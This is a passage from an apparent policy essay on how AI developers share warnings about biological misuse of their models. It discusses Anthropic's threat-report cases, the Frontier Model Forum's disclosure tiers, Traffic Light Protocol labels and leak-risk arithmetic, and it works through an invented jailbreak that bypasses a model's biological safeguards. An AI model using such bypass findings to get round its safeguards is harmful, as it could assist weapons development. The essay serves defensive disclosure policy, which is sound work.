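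The labs may have banned the same customers, tightened their filters, found that their models had given no dangerous answers, or done nothing. The "more permissive models" that the platform turned to afterwards could have belonged to a lab that ignored the warning, a lab that never received one, or a developer whose model anyone can download and run, in which case nobody could have cut off access. The remedies would be quite different in each case, but the published account is consistent with all of them.

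An authority that received the findings could have opened an investigation, checked the names against its own files, passed the findings to an ally or done nothing. Agencies seldom disclose such things, often for good reasons. But Anthropic doesn't even name the country whose authorities it told, and an agency that follows foreign weapons programmes could act on a warning very differently from a police force with no jurisdiction over the laboratory.

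Anthropic's use of the word "affected" may mean that it told only the labs whose models the platform was already using, and not those whose models it might use next. That is a sensible default for protecting confidential information, and it works when the culprit keeps using the same models. But this operator's service was sold on its ability to switch between models. Anthropic reports that biology requests went to "other" models in the following weeks, which suggests that a warning limited to the labs already involved would soon have been out of date. A broader warning could have described the platform's behaviour without naming the scientists, and it would have stayed useful after the accounts changed.

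Anthropic does not say whether it used the Frontier Model Forum's channel, though the platform's unauthorized access would probably have brought the case under the agreement.

### Were the other four cases shared?

Anthropic doesn't mention sharing the bird flu, one-hour grant, venom and toxin cases with anyone. It says that it banned the users and applied what it learned to its own safeguards. At the start of the report, Anthropic says of all kinds of misuse that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This could mean that it shared all of the biological cases or only one.

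For some other cases in the report, Anthropic says whom it told. It told government authorities about a user with links to Iran who was using Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces. In the dating-app case, it told other AI labs how the operators had used their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had got through their store reviews. Anthropic mentions no recipients for four of the five biological cases, which may mean that it shared nothing. But it also mentions none for several cases of conventional weapons development, which one would also expect it to report, so it may not list every contact.

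Anthropic's discussion of dual use suggests when it reports users to others. In a simple world, it writes, malicious uses would be obvious and it would report those users to the relevant authorities. None of the five cases was obviously malicious, yet Anthropic reported the virus platform. The reason seems to have been the presence of a competitor's model and a military institute, though the company does not say so explicitly. The one-hour grant case also involved a reseller with more than a dozen customers. The reseller's logins overlapped with those of a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so other developers would clearly have had an interest in hearing about it.

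Several news outlets did not make these distinctions. Fox Business wrote as though Anthropic had shared its findings on all five cases with governments and other labs. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) went further, reporting that the company had confirmed sharing "all findings". Readers of either article would think that the authorities had the matter under control, which the published evidence does not establish.

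### What the public version left out

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, explaining that identification could expose the people involved to harm. It said that it was also withholding the specific biological agents and research techniques, but it named the virus in one case and the type of virus in two others, and it described the aims of the work in more detail than a general reader needs. It also explained which cases its filters stopped, which they let through and why. A malicious reader would find that explanation more useful than most of the biology, and Anthropic would have done better to save it for a private version.

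A private version could have included several things that the public one lacks.

| Left out in public | What a recipient could do with it |
|---|---|
| The institutions and countries | An agency could compare them with what it knows about weapons programmes |
| The exact agents and methods | Government biologists could judge how dangerous the work was |
| The platform's name, accounts and payment details | Another developer could search its own records for the same operator |
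| The competitor whose model received the refused requests | That company could check what its model had answered |
| The conversations themselves | A second analyst could test Anthropic's interpretation |

It is unknown whether the labs and authorities received any of this. Anthropic's report published the web domains and network address that the dating-app operators had used, so that others could look for them, but it included no such list for the biological cases. An address alone does not necessarily identify a scientist, so Anthropic could perhaps have released some for the platform. It may have judged that this would put the people behind the platform at too much risk, or that the operator would have replaced the addresses within days.

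According to Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, two outsiders read the report before its release. They were Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Volz does not say whether they saw more than the public did. If they had seen the names and the conversations, they could have told readers whether the evidence supported Anthropic's suspicions.

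### How outsiders reacted

Weber went well beyond what Anthropic had claimed. He told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. In the same article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the work in the virus platform case was "meant to be weaponised". Weber may know things about these programmes that he can't discuss. He also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons and that their researchers should have no access to such models. Many readers will have concluded that the unnamed scientists came from one of these countries, which Anthropic had taken care not to say.

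Monarez saw the cases as real-world support for the fear that people would use AI covertly to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Other scientists were less alarmed. Wain-Hobson quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, now retired from the Institut Pasteur, who saw nothing in the examples that people could not have done without AI, though he thought that AI made the methods accessible to more people. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, said that current chatbots such as Claude had not transformed the threat, but that models specializing in biology might. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarizes a Guardian article, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said that AI amplifies the expertise that trained researchers already have. All five of Anthropic's cases fit that description.

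The most pointed objection came from the biologist Kristian Andersen, who described the work as basic research. He worried that a company such as Anthropic could decide for itself that research was dangerous "and then they can just shut it down". Wain-Hobson dismisses this, since academics have hardly been strict judges of their own field. Andersen still has a point, and it applies more strongly to sharing than to bans. A scientist who loses an account can usually find another tool, but one whose name goes to a foreign government, or to every large AI company, may never learn why a visa or a collaboration fell through. Anthropic's caveat that it does not allege harmful intent therefore matters most in the private version, which contains the names, and recipients should get the caveat with them.

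Others complained that so much depended on a company's goodwill. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. Representative Greg Casar said, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as quoted by Common Dreams. Neither was talking about passing warnings on to others, but that also depended on goodwill. Anthropic mentions no rule that obliged it to tell anyone about the virus platform.

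There were also reasons to suspect the company's motives. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation two days earlier, accusing the industry of acting irresponsibly. A report that shows a company catching dangerous users is good publicity at such a time. However, Anthropic had published three similar reports in 2025, and this one covered activity up to August, so September was a natural time to publish it. The report also includes embarrassing facts, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's help in building the platform.

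Press coverage also dropped qualifications from Anthropic's public warning. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic had not claimed. Scripps News described the 35 research efforts as potentially concerning, although Anthropic had called most of them ordinary science. A laboratory that received the findings in confidence could have asked Anthropic what it meant.

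By December 2026, no lab or agency appeared to have said publicly that it had received the warning. Governments took other steps out of a wider concern about AI and biology, not in reply to Anthropic's report. The head of MI5, the British security service, warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to obtain biological weapons. The UK also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant partly to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, and Google DeepMind is to work closely with it.

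### Have other companies disclosed similar cases?

Anthropic believed that no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The nearest comparison is Google's disclosure, in the same month, of the user who asked Gemini for instructions for making biological weapons. That user asked openly, whereas the users in Anthropic's cases were discreet. If Anthropic is right that open malice suggests an amateur, the Gemini user was probably less capable than the scientists in Anthropic's report. He would also be much easier to report, because the police could see what was wrong with his request without a virologist's help.

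Dawn Bloxwich's team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity across the company's models, according to The Irish Times. The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program* reports that the company searches its logs for signs of biological misuse and had formed more than 15 partnerships over a year with government agencies, biosecurity organizations and research institutions. The partners include the UK AI Security Institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Google DeepMind planned to extend the partnerships to threat intelligence within six to 12 months. Partners like these would be natural recipients of a biological warning, but the announcement gives no example of such a warning.

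Google also publishes regular reports on how attackers use AI. According to its subtitle, the May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is about the exploitation of software flaws and other stages of a cyberattack. In the months before Anthropic's report, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had warned in general terms that people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

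Police can also be the first to discover a case. Digi24 reported that officers in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others had used chatbots and AI search tools to research how to produce a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

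## How much detail does a useful warning need?

Recipients need different amounts of detail, so a developer that finds a flaw in its biological safeguards can write several versions of its warning, each suited to what its readers can do with it. In March 2025, the month its members signed their sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to do this for the results of biological tests.

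### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts 18 kinds of information by how widely a tester should share them. An asterisk in the table marks information that may belong in another tier, depending on what the test finds.

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, branch of biology, general method, type of participants, limitations and results on public tests; the models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\* and main findings\* |
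| Trusted networks | Agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers and go-betweens | Detailed methods; full accounts of who might cause harm and how\*, detailed interpretation of the results\*, techniques for getting more out of the model\* |
| Private | Those responsible for the fix, such as the developer, and national security bodies where appropriate | Training data and private test sets; specific vulnerabilities\* |

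By default, a tester should share a warning more widely only when it is highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

Whether to publish eight of the 18 kinds of detail depends on the result. For example, a public report should normally name the models it covers, but the Forum advises against drawing attention to a model that is especially good at producing harmful information and has weak safeguards. A report should normally give its main findings, unless one confirms a new threat or a flaw that people could exploit. It should include sample questions only if they teach nothing harmful, perhaps with a detail such as the name of a virus removed.

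If a developer publishes its results only when they are reassuring, attentive readers will learn to infer bad results from silence. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't discuss this problem, but it does suggest that a tester with alarming results might publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk. That would solve the problem if developers published the level every time, whatever it was.

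The Forum's recommendations on naming models can also conflict. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help reduce the risk, but it recommends against naming a model with a flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a publicly available model with such a flaw, and publicly available models are the ones that people can misuse.

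Specific vulnerabilities, which would include most jailbreaks, start in the private tier. The Forum allows wider release once a patch has removed the risk, or after a set period, such as 12 months. Until then, a tester may tell the trusted network that a model has a weakness, without naming the model or the method. The time limit stops a developer from keeping a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. But when anyone can download a model's weights, no patch reaches every copy, and automatic release would reveal a method of misuse that still works. Someone should review vulnerabilities in these models individually.

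Read literally, the private tier also excludes other developers, although the agreement signed that month lets Forum members send each other jailbreaks. The two documents are consistent if a jailbreak that works on several models is treated as concerning every developer affected. But a developer cannot tell whether it is affected until somebody has tried the jailbreak on its model.

The footnotes record some disagreement among the experts, mainly about model enhancements (such as extra tools or further training), which testers use to find out the most a model can do. Many experts wanted testers to publish these techniques, but the Forum was concerned that this could help attackers get the same performance. Without a consensus, the Forum put the techniques in the middle tier and suggested that testers might still publish general facts, such as how many hours they spent.

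Experts also disagreed about how much developers should disclose when they claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Some argued that developers should disclose much more in these cases, because the tests behind the claim have found nothing an attacker could use and outsiders need the details to check it. Their case is strong, since developers use these claims to justify releasing models. The exception is a test method whose disclosure would show an attacker how to look for the same ability in a different model.

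### Labels and tear-lines

Recipients also need to know with whom they may share a notice. Cybersecurity teams have long handled this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders apply to documents, emails and spoken remarks. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, gives the current definitions.

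| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organization's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label allows must ask the sender, so the protocol is a form of originator control. It depends on goodwill, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) describes it as not legally binding. US government bodies also use the labels, and the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) gives simplified definitions.

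Some of the rules would have odd results for biological warnings. A security manager who received a jailbreak marked RED, which seems the natural label for a dangerous finding, could not pass it to the engineer who would fix the filter. AMBER+STRICT would allow that. If the sender of a GREEN warning doesn't define the "community", recipients should assume that it means everyone who works in cybersecurity, so a carelessly labelled biological warning could reach thousands of people who have no use for it.

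A recipient may share an AMBER notice one step beyond its own organization. An agency may pass it to a partner agency that needs to know, but CISA advises the first agency to change the label to AMBER+STRICT so that the partner does not pass it to another organization. In a formal sharing group, only the managers may pass AMBER information to the members, and they need the sender's permission for AMBER+STRICT. Recipients may also use the information to protect others without showing them the document. For example, a cloud company could add a filter to the models it hosts without telling its customers why.

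These labels control who reads a document but don't change its content. An agency can also rewrite the content of a secret report as a tear-line, a part of the report that it can release to people without clearance. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires a tear-line to give the substance of the full report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations.

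Under the directive, the writer of a tear-line may leave things out, but the facts and judgements that remain must be consistent with the original. For raw threat reports, the tear-line must also indicate how far to trust the source. The source is "potentially credible" if the agency has grounds to believe it, and "undetermined" if there is too little information to judge. If the assessment changes later, the agency must tell everyone who received the tear-line. Recipients may propose wording that suits their needs, but the originator has to approve it. Most threat reports under originator control must come with a tear-line, which prevents the control from blocking the warning altogether.

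An AI company could adopt most of this. If an investigator writes the shareable paragraph along with the full report, the company can send it the same day, without waiting for lawyers to edit the whole report. The rule on consistency is especially important in warnings about suspected actors. A caveat like Anthropic's, that it did not allege harmful intent, should appear in every version, however short.

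### Sharing a signal without the content

In some cases companies can compare what they know without exchanging it. A hash function turns a piece of text, such as an email address, into a string of characters that is very hard to turn back into the original. If two developers hash the addresses of the users they have banned and compare the results, a match shows that they have banned the same person, and neither has to give the other a readable list.

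Hashing can only match data that is exactly the same. Changing one character of a jailbreak produces a completely different hash, so an attacker could avoid a match by adding a comma. Hashed account details would also not have caught the operator of the virus platform, who returned under new identities, unless the operator had reused something such as a payment card. Hashes don't fully protect privacy either, because anyone who holds the hashed list can hash millions of likely email addresses and search for matches. Companies therefore need to add a secret key or let a third party make the comparison.

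A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can pass on a subtler signal. The clearest public example concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a curated list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear energy and medicine, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The company learned what to look for, presumably without learning everything the agency knows about why those signs matter.

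FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate. Anthropic tested it on more than 300 invented prompts to protect users' privacy, and the NNSA checked its answers. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reported that the classifier was already running on real traffic and seemed to work well. The company promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar with the NNSA.

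A classifier that is 96% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. If 100 of a million conversations were dangerous, a classifier that was right 96% of the time about both dangerous and harmless ones would catch 96 of the dangerous conversations and also flag about 40,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 400 would be correct. Such a classifier can help staff decide where to look, but if a developer sent every flag to an agency, the agency would soon start ignoring them.

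Biology would be harder still, because dangerous biological knowledge is spread across published papers, most of which have good uses, whereas a single agency holds much of the secret knowledge about nuclear weapons. The list of indicators is also sensitive, because it shows which topics experts worry about. Sending other developers a finished classifier would reveal less than sending the list, but a person who can query it without limit can work out what it does and doesn't flag.

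### Scores without questions

A developer could also share its model's test score and keep the questions private. This is safe, but a score on its own is easy to misread. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a public report on OpenAI's o3 model. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no better and would have given a competitor no reason to worry. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio ran the version it recommends, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

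Another report, on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of the six tests. A useful score therefore comes with the test version, a human comparison and some account of how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

Three researchers examined three companies' reports from spring 2025. None of the reports included a sample test question, full details of how the testers had prompted the model, or a statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The third omission is the hardest to excuse, because a company can usually say what would change its mind without revealing anything sensitive. The researchers had all helped write the standard they applied, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

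McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed that standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and other organizations. It has 28 criteria. A company may leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a national AI security institute, and prints that party's statement about them. The company can also publish a sample question with the dangerous words blacked out and a note on how typical the question is of the test.

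An independent party can also run tests. Suppose a developer has a jailbreak that may work on its competitors' models. It could give the jailbreak to a testing body with access to all of those models, which could run it and tell each company only whether its own model had failed. Only companies whose models failed would then receive the jailbreak, so that they could fix the problem. This would avoid the difficulty in the Forum's tiers, because a developer would find out whether it was affected without first receiving the dangerous material.

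A body that holds every company's jailbreaks is an attractive target for thieves, and a careless test could miss a flaw and falsely reassure a company. Testing may also be slow, and it has to be repeated with each release because the next model may fail where the last one passed.

### One finding in four versions

An invented case shows how these methods work together. An outside testing firm discovers that a certain input gets a model past its biological safeguards. The model belongs to Company A, which rents out access to it and has not released the weights. The firm's contract allows it to warn others. Its notice to Company A, marked AMBER+STRICT, reads:

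> Ref. 118. The attached input gets your current model to answer questions in a category of biology that your policy blocks. It worked in 14 of 20 attempts with all safeguards on. We attach the settings, the version number and the conversations. We do not know whether anyone else has found it.

Company A can reproduce the fault, repair it, and search its records for anyone who has used the same input. Nobody else needs this much detail. Even inside the company, the engineer who repairs the filter needs the input but not the model's answers, which could go separately to one or two biologists.

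The other developers receive a shorter notice, also marked AMBER+STRICT. It refers to a catalogue of jailbreak types that all of them already hold.

> Ref. 118. An input of type 7 bypassed the biological safeguards on one developer's model in most attempts. It did not rely on anything specific to that model. We can run it on your model this week and tell you the result. If it works, we will send you the input.

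A developer can accept the offer and meanwhile watch its own traffic for inputs of that type. If the notice leaked, a stranger without the catalogue would learn only that someone had bypassed a developer's safeguards, which people already know happens.

The agency's notice contains nothing about the input. Company A has now repaired the fault and searched its records, so it can include the dates.

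> Ref. 118. From 2 March or earlier until 9 March, people using one widely available model could have obtained answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Two specialists judged with moderate confidence that the answers would be useful to a trained person and of little use to a beginner. The developer found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault.

The agency can compare the dates with what it knows about the groups it is watching. It can ask for the company's name and ask the company to keep its records, or send its own biologist to read the answers on the company's premises. The company marks this notice AMBER and lists the partner agencies that may see it. If the fault had still been unfixed, the company should have sent a shorter notice on the first day and added the dates later.

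Company A writes the public version itself, after the repair, and marks it CLEAR.

> Ref. 118. In March we repaired a weakness that an outside tester had reported in our model's biological safeguards. We found no sign of misuse. An independent institute has read the full report and confirms that the repair works.

Members of the public can't do much with such a notice directly, but journalists and legislators can count notices, compare companies, and ask the institute what it checked. The notice omits the type of input and how often it worked, and a reader who wanted to misuse the model would learn that this method no longer worked.

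The shared reference number prevents the agency from counting the same finding twice, which is easy to do when warnings are confidential. If the agency heard about the fault from the tester and again from a cloud company, it might otherwise conclude that the problem was spreading.

If anyone could download Company A's model, the company would have no repair to announce, and a public notice would advertise a permanent weakness. Companies that host the model would need a separate notice with enough detail to build a filter, and the agency might need one that it could rely on for years.

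### What a wider circle costs

Each version goes to a different number of people, and the risk of a leak rises quickly with the number. Suppose each recipient has the same probability *p* of leaking a warning while it remains sensitive, and that no recipient's leak makes another's more or less likely. Each one keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one leaks is therefore:

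1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each recipient of a warning independently had a 2% chance of leaking its details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six recipients, just over 50% with 35, and about 70% with 60. To bring the risk for 60 recipients back down to 11%, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to fall to 0.2%.

If the formula's 2% applies to each person, six companies that each let ten employees read a warning count as 60 recipients, not six. One careless reader can also add more risk than several careful ones. If six people each have a 1% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%, but if one of the six has a 20% chance, it rises to about 24%.

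A circle of recipients can grow too large in small steps, because each new recipient adds less risk than the one before. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the secret, the seventh adds about 1.8 percentage points to the total risk, while the sixty-first adds only 0.6, because by then the secret has probably leaked already. Whoever runs a channel should therefore decide how large the circle may become before anyone asks to join.

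Real leaks are not independent. Recipients may all use the same software or store the warning in the same shared system, so that one break-in exposes everything. When leaks cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same *p*. If either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance is just *p*. But a shared system also adds a danger, because it gives thieves one valuable target. Other links between recipients raise the risk. A journalist with a hint from one person can press a second to confirm it, and people tend to guard a secret less closely when they think many others already have it.

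The damage also depends on which version leaks. Suppose a leak of the full notice would do 100 units of harm and a leak of the shorter notice sent to other developers would do five. If all 60 recipients have the full notice, the expected harm is 70 units. If six have the full notice and 54 have the shorter one, the expected harm is about 11 units from the first group and three from the second, or roughly 15 in all. These numbers are made up, but the gap would remain large under most reasonable choices. Sending most recipients the shorter notice reduces expected harm nearly as much as sending them nothing, and they still get a warning.

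The formula does not include the benefit of telling people. Warning a seventh developer whose model has the same flaw may justify far more than 1.8 percentage points of risk, but adding a seventh reader at a company that already has the warning may bring no benefit.

### The case for withholding

*Types of information hazards*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Bostrom's categories, distinguishes a data hazard, such as a blueprint, from an idea hazard, where a general idea creates risk without a detailed specification. Leaving the working input out of a notice about a jailbreak deals with the data hazard, and the idea that safeguards can fail is already common knowledge. But if the notice reports a capability of concern that nobody thought a model could have, the fact itself may be the dangerous part. Redaction can't make that notice both safe and informative, so it should go to fewer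 people.

Even a warning with no technical content can do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme.

How much to withhold depends on who might misuse the information. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share easily discovered facts widely if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because those attackers probably know the facts already or will soon find them. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, sharing even an easily discovered fact may give many of them something they would never have found themselves. AI makes this second group more important, since the fear about chatbots is largely that they will help people who lack training. However, all of Anthropic's published cases involved trained scientists.

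Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal. A developer could apply this to its own findings by restricting the answers that most surprised its specialists to the smallest group of people and giving less protection to answers found in any textbook.

Secrets can also get out through people who mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each act alone, for example by publishing a secret. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each makes random errors in judging whether publication would help. If publication would do harm, and each person has probability *p* of wrongly thinking it would help, the chance that at least one publishes is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of people.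 When the typical error is as large as the harm, four people are enough to make publication about as likely as not. Only about four governments are thought to have known the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, and each had kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive* magazine pieced it together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was harmful.

Each recipient of a warning can leak it without the others' agreement, so some leaks will be deliberate and made by people who believe they are doing the right thing. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could discuss their reasons with the others, allow for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic of the group, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. The paper acknowledges that a discussion detailed enough to settle the disagreement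 may itself spread the dangerous information.

The same mathematics is an argument against secrecy when any one party can block a good action. Suppose six companies must all agree before a warning goes to the police, and each independently has a 10% chance of objecting wrongly. A justified warning would then fail 47% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent lets the most nervous member block the warning, even though it may feel safe. Originator control is better in this respect because only one party can refuse, although that party may have the most to lose.

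Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that their principle would have discouraged Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, since most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may be more likely to remember leaks that turned out well, and that a fair vote might have included outsiders. They concede that their principle would make matters worse in a group already biased against acting alone.

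This concession matters for AI companies because competition, legal caution and the wish to release products on time all discourage them from sending confidential warnings. The principle also applies only to people acting for the common good, so a company cannot use it to justify staying silent to protect a launch date. The argument is strong against one person publishing a dangerous finding, but much weaker against telling a single agency in confidence.

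### Why a vague warning may fail

Withholding details can also delay the correction of errors. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of a dangerous toxin that existing treatments did not appear to neutralize. The journal let them publish their papers without the genetic sequence because no treatment was known to work. According to Lewis and colleagues, this decision severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally received samples of the organism, they found that the toxin was less distinct than reported and that existing treatments worked against it.

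The scientists had acted responsibly by the standards of the time, but their warning was hard to correct because it was alarming and most experts could not check it. An AI developer could create the same problem by telling others that its model had reached a frightening level in biology while refusing, for safety reasons, to say on which test. Competitors might then tighten their safeguards unnecessarily or dismiss the warning as advertising.

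Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors, and they don't conclude that the scientists should have published everything. They suggest intermediate measures, such as checking who is asking for the information. They also think the decision should take into account the worst possible outcome. In the toxin case, they considered that to be a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, which favoured at least limited disclosure. For research that might help someone start a catastrophic epidemic, the reasons for disclosure would have to be stronger.

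Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when nobody knows how hazardous a finding is, because underestimating the danger is usually worse than overestimating it. But they also place a high value on information that would settle the question, and someone has to see the finding to produce that information. For most AI findings, both points favour showing the full material early to two or three people who can judge it, before deciding who else should hear. A developer that considers a finding too dangerous to describe to its competitors should at least be able to name someone outside the company who has examined it.

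## Has biology shared hazardous findings within a restricted circle before?

Biologists have tried at least twice to give a hazardous finding only to the people who needed it. The first attempt concerned bird flu research, and the US government gave up on it in 2012. The second went much better. It began in 2023, after researchers led by Microsoft found a weakness in the software that DNA synthesis firms use to check orders. Synthesis firms also have their own warning problem, since a customer rejected by one firm can take the same order to another.

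### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two research groups with US government funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Scientists had been unsure whether it could adapt to spread among mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*.

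Before either journal published, US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. Its members explained their reasoning in a January 2012 article, included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the risk of harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They wanted the journals to publish the main result, so that health officials could prepare, but to leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. They called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. The board's acting chair later told the Senate, in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (Keim, 2012), that all the members had opposed full publication but had split over whether to accept redacted versions.

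Redaction alone would also have kept the details from people who could put them to good use, such as laboratories that watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. In December 2011, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, announced that the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the government had "led us to understand" that such a system would exist. The board had therefore recommended redaction while relying on the government to provide access.

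### Why the restricted system never appeared

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. The group included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They then considered which organization would run a system for restricted sharing, how to decide who could join, how to send the material securely, and how to get some assurance that recipients would keep it confidential.

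According to the meeting's report, the practical problems were insurmountable, chiefly because the recipients would be so varied and widely scattered. Knowledgeable scientists could also have worked out what was missing, since neither group had used new methods. The participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the information, but accepted that the world might need a restricted system later. The meeting also called for full publication, but Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, did not support that step, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*.

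The WHO also had reason to worry that secrecy would discourage countries from sharing flu samples. Under an agreement that took effect in May 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, some countries might have seen restricted results as contrary to that agreement and become less willing to send samples. Many countries had a strong claim to the details, and their cooperation mattered more to flu surveillance than any single paper.

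The oddest difficulty came from export-control law, which restricts the international transfer of technology that could help someone make weapons and can cover information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share it openly. Once the two groups had agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption and became subject to both US and Dutch controls. Even the board needed special licences from both governments before foreign experts at its March meeting could read the revised papers, which they were given on paper and had to hand back. Under US rules, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so a laboratory could need a licence to brief its own foreign staff.

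CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* reported that these laws would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. That probably overstates the problem, since the licences for the March meeting show that governments could approve individual readers. But a system for laboratories in many countries would have needed such approvals constantly, and waiting for them during an outbreak could have defeated its purpose.

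The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the NIH, explored a restricted system and rejected it as infeasible for these papers. According to Imperiale, officials told the board in late March that "various legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing the papers with only some people. The government had announced its plan only three months earlier and had not settled who would store the material, how to vet future applicants or what would happen to a recipient who passed it on. The Congressional Research Service thought the government might be able to solve these problems with enough investment, since it already vetted scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. But it could hardly have done so in one winter, while two journals were waiting to publish.

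### Why the board changed its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority reasoned that the information did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, that it could improve the surveillance of wild viruses, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on pandemics. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly and immediately.

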